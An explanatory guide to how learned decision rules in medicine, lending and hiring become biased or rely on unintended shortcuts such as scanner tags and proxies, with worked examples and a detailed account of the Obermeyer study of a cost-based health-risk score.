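# Biased and Unexpected Decision Rules in Well-Intentioned Automated Systems, and How to Test for Them

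## What a learned decision rule is, and what it means for it to go wrong

Many organisations use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Banks use them to estimate whether applicants will repay loans, courts to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and hospitals to estimate which patients are about to become seriously ill. In a traditional system an expert writes out the conditions for each decision, while in a machine-learning system a program derives them from records of past cases. The result is a learned decision rule, which maps the facts recorded about a case to a decision or a score. Because nobody writes such a rule by hand, and often nobody can read it, its decisions may be worse for some groups of people than for others, or may depend on details its makers did not intend it to use, even when everyone involved wants the same thing.

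### How a system learns a rule from past cases

Suppose a hospital runs an extra-care programme in which specially trained nurses closely monitor patients with chronic illnesses. Places are limited, so the hospital wants a system that picks out the sickest patients. Its developers collect the records of several thousand past patients. Each record has inputs, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the system learns to predict. The label might be whether the patient had an emergency admission during the following year, which is related to how sick the patient was but is not a direct measure of it.

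During training, the program starts from a rule with many adjustable numbers, compares the rule's predictions with the labels, and changes the numbers to reduce the gap. A common measure of the gap is the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − label)² over all past cases. If the developers also want another property, such as equal treatment of men and women, but leave it out of the measure, training won't adjust the numbers to achieve it.

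The finished rule usually gives a score between 0 and 1. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the ideal case, in which the score equals the share of people with the same recorded facts for whom the outcome occurs. A score of 0.7 then means that the outcome occurs for 70% of patients with the same recorded facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of reoffending, where a score of 0.7 can be accurate for someone who does not reoffend if seven in ten people who receive that score do.

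The hospital turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging everyone above it. If missing a sick patient is exactly as bad as flagging a healthy one, the best threshold is 1/2. If a miss is ten times as bad, flagging a patient with probability p of serious illness is worthwhile whenever 10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 0.09. Someone has to choose the figure of ten, because it can't be learned from the data.

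Before using the rule, the developers run a held-out test, measuring its errors on records they set aside before training. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describes this as a statistical estimate of the expected error on a random future example. The estimate is good if future patients resemble those in the records, and it covers only errors in predicting the label, whatever the label records. Because the held-out records come from the same source as the training records and carry the same kind of label, the test can't reveal problems with the source or the label.

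### Aligned interests

We call interests aligned when the people who build and run a system want the same outcome as the people subject to its decisions. The hospital wants to treat the sickest patients first because that prevents emergencies. The patients also support this as a principle for ordering the list, though any one of them may still hope for a place.

This rules out malice, so nobody is trying to keep some group of patients out. It also rules out conflicts over the goal, such as one between patients and an insurer who profits by turning away the costly ones. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of people who decide with an algorithm's help. In the model, the designer and the decision-maker both want to minimise risk, and bias arises from mistaken beliefs. Bias from conflicting preferences is a separate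 problem with different remedies.

The hospital may still mismeasure its goal. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes a real system for choosing patients for such programmes. Its designers used past spending as a measure of illness, so Black patients tended to get lower scores than white patients who were no sicker. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study that uncovered this, called it "not a story of good and evil". The records may also be unrepresentative of the people or places the system will serve. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns only from Pittsburgh's streets, picks up the local driving customs, and is then used across the United States. Finally, a rule can give the right answers for the wrong reason, because some detail in the old records happened to correlate with illness.

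*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Both must put a goal into terms that a machine or another party can carry out, and those terms may leave out part of the goal. Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, include such cases in their field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists systems that disproportionately reject loan applicants from minority groups among its examples of misaligned models. Alignment between people is different from alignment between a rule and what people want. The people in the hospital are aligned with one another, but the rule fails to match what they all want.

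One might hope that a program with no reason to disadvantage anybody would be impartial. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, showed with a small invented example why it need not be. Job applicants belong to two groups of equal size. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each applicant's résumé score x equals true aptitude plus random noise. The program never learns who belongs to which group. It fits the straight line with the smallest mean squared error, which is

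prediction = (2/3)x.

The line pulls every prediction towards the overall average of zero, which is sensible because an outstanding résumé is partly luck. But average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, while the average predictions are 2/3 and −2/3. The line therefore underrates applicants in A by a third of a point on average and overrates those in B by the same amount. The gap between the groups' average errors is 0.67, and averaging over 10,000 simulated training sets gave the same figure. The labels are correct and neither group is a minority. The gap comes from the quantity that the program minimises, so more data would not help. Using real records of 43,303 university students, Thomas and colleagues found that three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women.

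### Bias and unexpected criteria

A learned rule can fail people in two ways, and either can occur without the other. It can be biased, meaning that its decisions or errors differ systematically with an attribute such as sex, age or ethnicity. It can also rely on an unexpected criterion, a factor that affects the decision although nobody chose it.

The line through the résumé scores is biased but contains no unexpected criterion, since its builders picked its only input. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen from the absorption of light, show the same problem in practice, though they are measuring devices and not learned models. During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England supplied them to patients at home, with guidance to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Both the criterion and the threshold were public. *The impact of skin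 tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five models of the device with blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of measurements on patients with lighter skin and 7.6 to 62.2% on patients with darker skin, depending on the model.

An example of the opposite case is software that judges from a photograph whether a patch of skin is cancerous. Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin near a lesion they intend to remove, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists these markings among the features that diagnostic models have learned to exploit. If surgeons mark patients of every group equally often, a rule that looks for ink will be wrong equally often in every group. A comparison between groups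 will then show no difference, but the rule will still be of little use on a lesion that no surgeon has seen yet.

In practice, a decision rule is often both biased and unexpected. When sex or race correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't cause it, a model can learn to use that attribute to make decisions. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), this leads to systematic error on minority subgroups.

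### Two senses of "bias"

The definition of bias just given is descriptive, but in everyday speech and much of the literature, the word usually implies a moral judgment. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins with "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust" outcomes. It then reports that some critics find even the term "bias" too mild, because it makes racism sound like an accidental technical fault.

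The descriptive sense of "bias" is older. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* defines bias as any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. The paper reports that women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers. This deviates from their share of the population and may point to an injustice, but establishing the injustice takes a moral standard and more facts. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, likewise call any systematic shift in decisions a bias if an attribute of the input causes it. One of the seven language models they tested on hiring selected applicants for interview 4 percentage points more often when the résumé showed better Spanish, and it seldom gave this as a reason. Few people would object to this for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but they might for another job.

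A tester can measure bias in the descriptive sense without first deciding what is fair, a question that philosophers and computer scientists have not settled. But the measurement alone is not enough to decide what to do. Medical images are a hard case because they contain traces of the patient's age and other characteristics. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out that a model that uses these traces to predict disease may be relying on a misleading stand-in for the disease, or on biology that the characteristic and the disease share.

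### Counting the errors

Suppose the hospital's rule scores 1,000 patients, and doctors then examine all of them and find that 100 are seriously ill. The numbers are invented.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 820 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

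Four rates follow from the table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The selection rate is the share of all patients whom the rule flags: 150/1,000, or 15%.
- The false positive rate is the share of patients flagged among those who are not seriously ill: 80/900, or about 9%.
- The false negative rate is the share of patients missed among those who are seriously ill: 30/100, or 30%.
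- The share of flags that are wrong is 80/150, or about 53%.

People often confuse the second of these with the fourth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines the "false positive rate" as the number of wrong flags divided by all flags, which is the fourth. For this hospital the two rates are 9% and 53%, so it helps to check the denominator of any published rate.

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the rule classifies correctly, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%. A rule that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but find no sick patients. *Classification* gives a similar example about traffic deaths, in which a system that always predicts no fatal accident is nearly always right but worthless.

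Accuracy also does not measure how errors are distributed between groups. Suppose 800 of the patients belong to one group and 200 to another, and a tenth of each group is seriously ill. In the larger group, the rule finds 62 of the 80 sick patients and wrongly flags 70 healthy ones. In the smaller group, it finds 8 of 20 and wrongly flags 10. These figures add up to the table above, and accuracy is 89% in both groups, but the rule misses 22.5% of the sick patients in the larger group and 60% in the smaller. High accuracy can also hide an unexpected criterion, because a rule that detects ink on the skin scores well as long as the test photographs have ink in the same places as the training photographs.

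Waterbirds is a standard test in which the background of a picture usually, but not always, matches the kind of bird. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training produces high average accuracy on data of this sort, but only 57.3% accuracy on the group of Waterbirds pictures where it does worst. Choosing the model with the best average accuracy can even lead to worse performance on some images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on several collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system. Across all of those images, models with higher accuracy on the original collections also tended to do better on the new one (a correlation of 0.86). On a subset of 55,000 images, they tended to do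 worse (a correlation of −0.60). The researchers searched for a subset with this property, so its size doesn't indicate how often such reversals cause problems. But the reversal did not appear in random subsets or in the images that the models most often got wrong.

A tester therefore needs several checks. Their order matters because an error rate means little if the label records the wrong thing. A workable order follows.

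1. Ask what the label measures, and whether that is what people want.
2. Find out whether the system can guess the answer without the evidence that ought to decide it.
3. Compare decisions and errors across groups.
4. Change one detail of a case at a time and see whether the decision changes.
5. Search for criteria that nobody thought to test.
6. Try the system in new places, then on live cases while nobody acts on its output, then in a small pilot.
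7. Repair the rule, and run the tests again.
8. Decide whether to release the system.

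## How training arrives at a rule nobody intended

Training lowers the average error on past cases, and any recorded detail that predicts the label can help lower it. The calculation does not distinguish details a doctor would accept as evidence from other details. If a detail with no medical meaning predicts the diagnosis better than the signs of the disease, the rule with the smallest error will depend mainly on that detail.

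### A scanner tag that outweighs the disease

Suppose a hospital wants a rule that detects a lung disease from X-rays, and half the patients in its records have the disease. The real sign is a shadow on the lung, whose presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 85% of cases. Each image also has a corner tag identifying the scanner. Staff use a portable scanner for most sick patients and a fixed one for most others, so the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tag and the shadow are independent. For 10,000 patients, these invented figures give the following results.

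| | Shadow matches diagnosis | Shadow does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Tag matches diagnosis | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Tag does not match | 425 | 75 |

The tag and the shadow point to different diagnoses in 1,850 cases. The tag is right in 1,425 of them (77%), so following it there produces fewer errors than following the shadow.

Training reaches this result by adjusting two weights. Each clue counts as +1 if it points to disease and −1 if it points to health, and the rule computes

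score = (tag weight × tag) + (shadow weight × shadow).

The score is the logarithm of the odds of disease, so zero means a probability of 50% and a positive score means that disease is more likely. Both weights start at zero, and at each step the program moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for yes-or-no labels, the error at first falls at a rate of 0.45 as the tag weight rises and 0.35 as the shadow weight rises. The tag weight therefore grows faster from the start. Training ends when no further change helps, at

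tag weight = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

shadow weight = log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

The rule always gives the answer the tag indicates, because the tag's 2.94 outweighs the shadow's 1.73. The shadow changes only the probability the rule assigns to that answer, which is 99% when the two clues agree and 77% when they conflict.

The rule scores 95% on the held-out test because the test images come from the same hospital. At a second hospital, where patients go to whichever scanner is free, the tag carries no information and the rule scores 50%. A rule that used only the shadow would still score 85%. When the tag and the shadow conflict at the second hospital, the original rule still has 77% confidence but is right only 15% of the time. More records from the first hospital would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the same two weights more precise.

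*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* expresses overall error as the sum of each group's error multiplied by that group's share of the cases. At the first hospital, the tag matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients but not for the other 5%. Following the tag therefore gives an overall error of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 5%, while following the shadow gives 15% in both groups. At the second hospital the two groups are equally large, so the tag's error rises to 50%. The equation also applies to groups of people, so a one-point improvement for a group that makes up 95% of the records lowers the average error as much as a 19-point improvement for the remaining 5%.

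### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups failures of this kind as shortcut learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Other papers, including *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), use the word for the misleading feature itself, which predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to the question. The scanner tag is a shortcut in this second sense.

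Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules would have worked on pictures with the original arrangement: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers could tell which rule the network had learned only by testing it on pictures that broke the arrangement. Their paper also describes a pneumonia detector that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia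 was at each hospital, the detector made fairly good predictions with little information about the lungs.

When several rules are possible, a network may end up using one because it is easier to learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, how easy a rule is to learn depends on the network's design, the data, the error measure and the training procedure. Standard procedures tend towards simple functions, and training with cross-entropy tends to stop a network from learning more once it has a simple predictor. In the scanner example, raising the shadow weight at the start reduces the error at a rate of 0.35. If the tag weight had already reached 2.94 while the shadow weight was still zero, the rate would be only 0.07, because using the tag would already have removed most of the error. In a model with only two weights, the shadow weight still reaches 1.73 eventually. But a deep network must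 first learn to detect shadows from raw pixels, and with so little error left to remove, it may never learn to do so well.

A shortcut can matter even when it is rare in the training data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They planted one actor's name in a few positive reviews and another's in a few negative ones, 0.3% of the training set in all. Putting the actor linked to the opposite sentiment into a test review then lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of training reviews, the model misclassified every review in which the name and the sentiment conflicted.

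### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a shortcut occupied one identifiable part of a network, a tester could look for it there. Recent studies have found such parts in some models, though shortcuts are not always so confined. In the film-review model, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the internal signals produced by a planted name with those produced by a neutral one, component by component, and tracked how the prediction changed. An early layer retrieved information about the name. A few attention heads (components that carry information between word positions) near the output then pushed the prediction towards a label based on the name alone. Copying the signals from just these components into reviews with neutral names reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

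*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) found that no single layer was responsible for image models' reliance on misleading features. In one test, nearly every training picture had a clearly visible digit in the corner, with a different digit for each kind of object. On pictures where the digit was unrelated to the object, one standard network's error rate rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. Tsoy and Konstantinov then trained pairs of networks that shared some layers. In each pair, the remaining layers of one network learned from clean pictures, and those of the other learned from marked pictures. Earlier layers mostly picked up the misleading feature, while later layers mostly lost the real one. When only the last layer learned from clean pictures, 67 to 88% of the extra error disappeared, depending on the network and the dataset, so the earlier layers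 had evidently kept most of the information needed for the real task.

Results from other kinds of model are also mixed. *SpurAudio* (2026) found that sound classifiers pick up misleading background noise from the first layer onwards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied a different shortcut, in which the language model Qwen recalls memorised answers, and located it mainly in layers 18 to 20.

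*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the scanner tag. The researchers examined the 144 attention heads of an image model trained on everyday photographs. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the corner where hospitals print text, and it still did so in 121 of those 123 after further training on X-rays. Yet switching the head off in a working X-ray classifier changed only 5% of its predictions, at about the same rate whether or not the head had concentrated on the corner. The researchers infer that other components carry the same information, but the result would fit equally well if the model detects the text and hardly uses it for the diagnosis.

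### Rules that tie on the held-out test

In the scanner example, the shortcut scores best, so a developer who gave it up would see the held-out score fall from 95% to 85%. Sometimes the good rule and the bad one score the same. Suppose instead that the tag and the shadow agreed in every training case, and both matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. A rule based only on the tag would then make the same predictions on those cases as one based only on the shadow. Both would score 95% on the held-out test, but at the second hospital the tag rule would score 50% and the shadow rule 95%. Which rule training produces could depend on the starting weights, which programs usually draw at random.

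Underspecification means that many different rules score equally well on the held-out test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The early data can't distinguish these two cases, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second.

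D'Amour and colleagues trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They trained one image classifier 50 times. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

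The team also produced 100 versions of BERT, a language model, that rated how similar two sentences were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then had each version compare a sentence about, say, a doctor with the same sentence about a man and the same sentence about a woman. They correlated the gap between the two ratings with the real share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 in some versions to 0.7 in others and had little to do with accuracy, so a version could do the task well without strongly associating sex with occupation.

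Medical systems varied too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network types. All 15 scored within a narrow range on the held-out test. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records. The evidence is weaker for ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions. Some had larger gaps in accuracy between skin types than others, but for most skin types the variation was no greater than chance would produce.

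A test for bias applies to one trained model and may not hold for the next, even if the developers retrain on the same data. The random seed used in training can also decide individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two versions of a language model that are each right in 60% of cases but give the same answer in only 20%. If one version rejects someone, the other might well have accepted them.

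Since the tied rules have the same held-out score, choosing between them takes outside knowledge. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that this knowledge differs from task to task. A bird classifier should use shape and ignore the background, while a traffic sign classifier can reasonably put colour before shape. When rules are tied, using such knowledge need not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues withheld the time of day from the kidney model, and its held-out score stayed the same.

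### Why deleting a protected attribute is not enough

Developers who worry that a rule will use sex or race often delete that column from the data. If the remaining facts reveal the attribute, training can reconstruct its effect. Take a company that trains a rule on its managers' past decisions about whom to interview. For an applicant whose sex is missing from the record, the prediction with the smallest error is

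P(woman | other facts) × P(interview | other facts, woman) + P(man | other facts) × P(interview | other facts, man).

Suppose managers interviewed 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, and a rule is trained on their decisions with the column for sex deleted. If the rest of a résumé makes it 90% likely that the applicant is a woman, the rule predicts a 42% chance of an interview (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). If it makes it 90% likely that the applicant is a man, the rule predicts 58%. Deleting the column reduces the gap only from 20 percentage points to 16, because other details in the résumé act as proxies for sex. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

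Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names did not stop it from preferring men, because it could infer sex from details such as the names of women's colleges. Other proxies can be much harder to spot. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) showed that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

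Radiologists generally believed that a medical image did not show a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that trained networks could predict patients' self-reported race from such images. Success was measured as the probability that a network scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. The networks still succeeded on X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognize them as X-rays. The researchers found no part of the image, and no single feature, that explained the result.

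The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were much less accurate on race. Their accuracy on race did not carry over well to another institution and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks specifically to predict race, which shows that the images contain that information, but a network trained to find pneumonia might not use it. Cajas and colleagues tested this somewhat more directly by looking for traces of sex, age and race in the numbers that image models use to represent chest X-rays, and found modest evidence of them. They excluded three detection methods that gave a positive result even on data with nothing to find. Of the remaining ten, between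 two and five gave a positive result, depending on the model and the attribute. However, a model can encode an attribute without it affecting the diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but they base this on earlier studies that found unequal error rates, which can have other causes, such as poorer labels for one group. To show that a model uses an attribute, a tester has to change the relevant information and see whether the diagnosis changes.

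### Outcomes that depend on the decision

The training records discussed so far contain an outcome for every case, but in many systems the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have.

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%. Its model predicts 70% for self-employed applicants, but 90% of them would repay. The lender refuses them all, so it never collects the repayment records that would show the mistake, and retraining on new records doesn't correct it. If the model instead predicted 90% and the true rate were 70%, the lender would approve these applicants, see the defaults and adjust. Mistaken refusals can therefore outlast mistaken approvals, even though they lose the lender business and it would want to correct them.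 A held-out test can't reveal the problem because it contains only people who received loans.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a hospital gives extra care to a patient its rule flags, and the care prevents an emergency, the hospital will record a flagged patient who had no emergency. A rule retrained on those records may learn that such patients are at low risk.

Fraud inspections can create a feedback loop when the results of inspections chosen by one rule are used to train the next. For example, two districts might have equal numbers of businesses, with 10% fraudulent in each. An agency happens to make 60 inspections in the north and 40 in the south, and finds six cases in the north and four in the south. A rule trained on the number of cases found will rate the north as 1.5 times as risky as the south. If the agency divides the next year's inspections in proportion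 to these ratings, it will again make 60 and 40, and the false difference will persist year after year. If it sends every inspector north, it will find ten cases there and none in the south, which seems to confirm the rule. Dividing the cases found by the number of inspections would give 10% in both districts and expose the mistake, but only while inspectors still visit both districts and choose businesses the same way in each.

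Geirhos and colleagues warn that such loops may increase a model's reliance on the majority group. For instance, people may stop using a service that works badly for them. The next training records would then contain fewer of them, and the model's errors on them would count for even less in the average error that training minimises.

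## Checking what the system is rewarded for

Training fits whatever quantity the developers give it, so a tester starts by comparing that quantity with what people actually want. The tester writes down the real goal, then the label or reward signal exactly as the system uses it, and looks for cases where the two part. (A reward signal is a score given to a model's outputs during training, which the model learns to raise.)

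Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) drew on their work with dozens of organisations to write the guide *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. They call the real goal the ideal target and the label the actual target. Label choice bias arises when the two differ in a way that disadvantages some group. They found this bias far more often than the other kind of failure, in which a system has the right target but is inaccurate for some people, as pulse oximeters are for patients with darker skin. No automatic check can find label choice bias unless someone states the goal, because the data contain nothing about what the label was supposed to stand for.

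### Writing down the goal and the label

Finding out what a system predicts can take some persistence. The *Playbook* imagines a tester asking a health organisation's staff what their "risk engine" predicts. They answer "risk", but nothing in the records has that name. The tester has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the software predicts each patient's healthcare costs over the next year. To find the goal, the tester asks what decision the score informs. The staff use it to choose patients for an extra-care programme, so the goal is to find people whose health needs the programme could meet.

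The tester then asks who might score high on one and low on the other. Two equally ill patients will have different costs if one of them cannot get to a doctor. The *Playbook* lists several other mismatches found in health care.

| System | Real goal | Label | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Conditions needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
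| Predicting missed appointments | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients miss appointments because they face barriers to care |
| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A code for the disease in an insurance transaction | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |
| Grading arthritis of the knee | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

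Other fields have the same difficulty. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* points out that lenders want to know who is creditworthy but have records of income and employment, and that courts want to know who will commit crimes but have records of arrests. The problem is older than machine learning. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for new staff. The prison system wanted strong staff but measured applicants' size instead of testing their strength, which excluded many women.

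### Comparing a second measure at equal scores

A tester who suspects a mismatch can then find a second measure of the real goal and check whether people with equal scores are also equal on that measure. This requires only the scores and some outcome data, so an outsider can do it without seeing how the model works.

1. Rank everyone by score and divide them into bands, such as percentiles.
2. Within each band, average the label separately for each group. A gap means that the rule predicts its own label badly for someone.
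3. Within each band, average the second measure separately for each group. A gap here means that people with the same score differ in what the score was meant to capture.
4. Test the gap statistically at the threshold where decisions change, and repeat the comparison with other measures of the goal.

If R is the score, Y the second measure, and A and B two groups, the rule passes the third step when

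E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B],

where E[Y | R, A] is the average of Y among members of group A with score R. The comparison holds the score fixed because groups may really differ in how ill they are, and a rule that reflects this is doing its job. The tester wants to know whether two people whom the rule treats alike have the same need.

Some decisions call for a different comparison. In an emergency department, quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, but leaving a critically ill patient to wait may do a great deal. So when the *Playbook*'s team studied triage at a large medical centre, they asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. The team then used diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes to identify these conditions in the records, and counted how often the existing triage system caught them. It caught them much more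 often in white patients than in Black patients.

### A health-risk score that predicted cost

The best-known use of this procedure found racial bias in software used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product of a kind that, by industry estimates, scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. Unlike most outside researchers, the team had access to the scores, the inputs, the label, and the patients' later medical records.

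The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims to score every patient. The claims recorded age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The software did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

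The label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally need and receive more care, insurance claims record spending precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products of this kind, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

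The software passed when tested on cost, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A tester who checked only cost would have concluded that the software underrated Black patients' costs slightly at most.

The researchers then counted active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the 5.7 mmHg difference in systolic blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and the difference in diabetes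 severity to a 30% difference.

Both results can hold because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Comparing average spending without accounting for illness would have hidden this, because Black patients in the study had more illnesses on average and so cost more ($8,442 against $7,540). Black patients also had fewer planned procedures such as inpatient surgery and fewer visits to specialists, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

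The study could not measure how much each possible cause contributed. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have reason to distrust the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Whatever the causes, a rule that predicts spending accurately will reproduce their effect.

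To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation selected people by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no system could know in advance. These numbers therefore don't show what a corrected system would achieve, though press reports often present them that way.

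### What a different label changed

The researchers trained three new rules on the hospital's own data, and these give a better idea of what a correction could achieve. The rules had the same inputs and training procedure and differed only in the label. The researchers then looked at the top 3% of scores among patients held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
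|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The patients in that group then accounted for less of the future spending, which matters to a hospital whose main aim is to save money but hardly matters to one that wants to reach the sickest patients. Any of the three labels would have been easy to defend in a planning meeting, and ordinary measures of accuracy would not have revealed how differently the choice of label affected Black patients.

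The product came from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that the company welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the conclusions misleading. Optum argued that cost was only one of many considerations and that doctors' knowledge of their patients was the most important. The study contains some evidence that doctors at this hospital corrected little of the bias, although they had the authority to do so. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within what chance would produce. Picking those with the worst predicted health among these patients would have given 26.9%.

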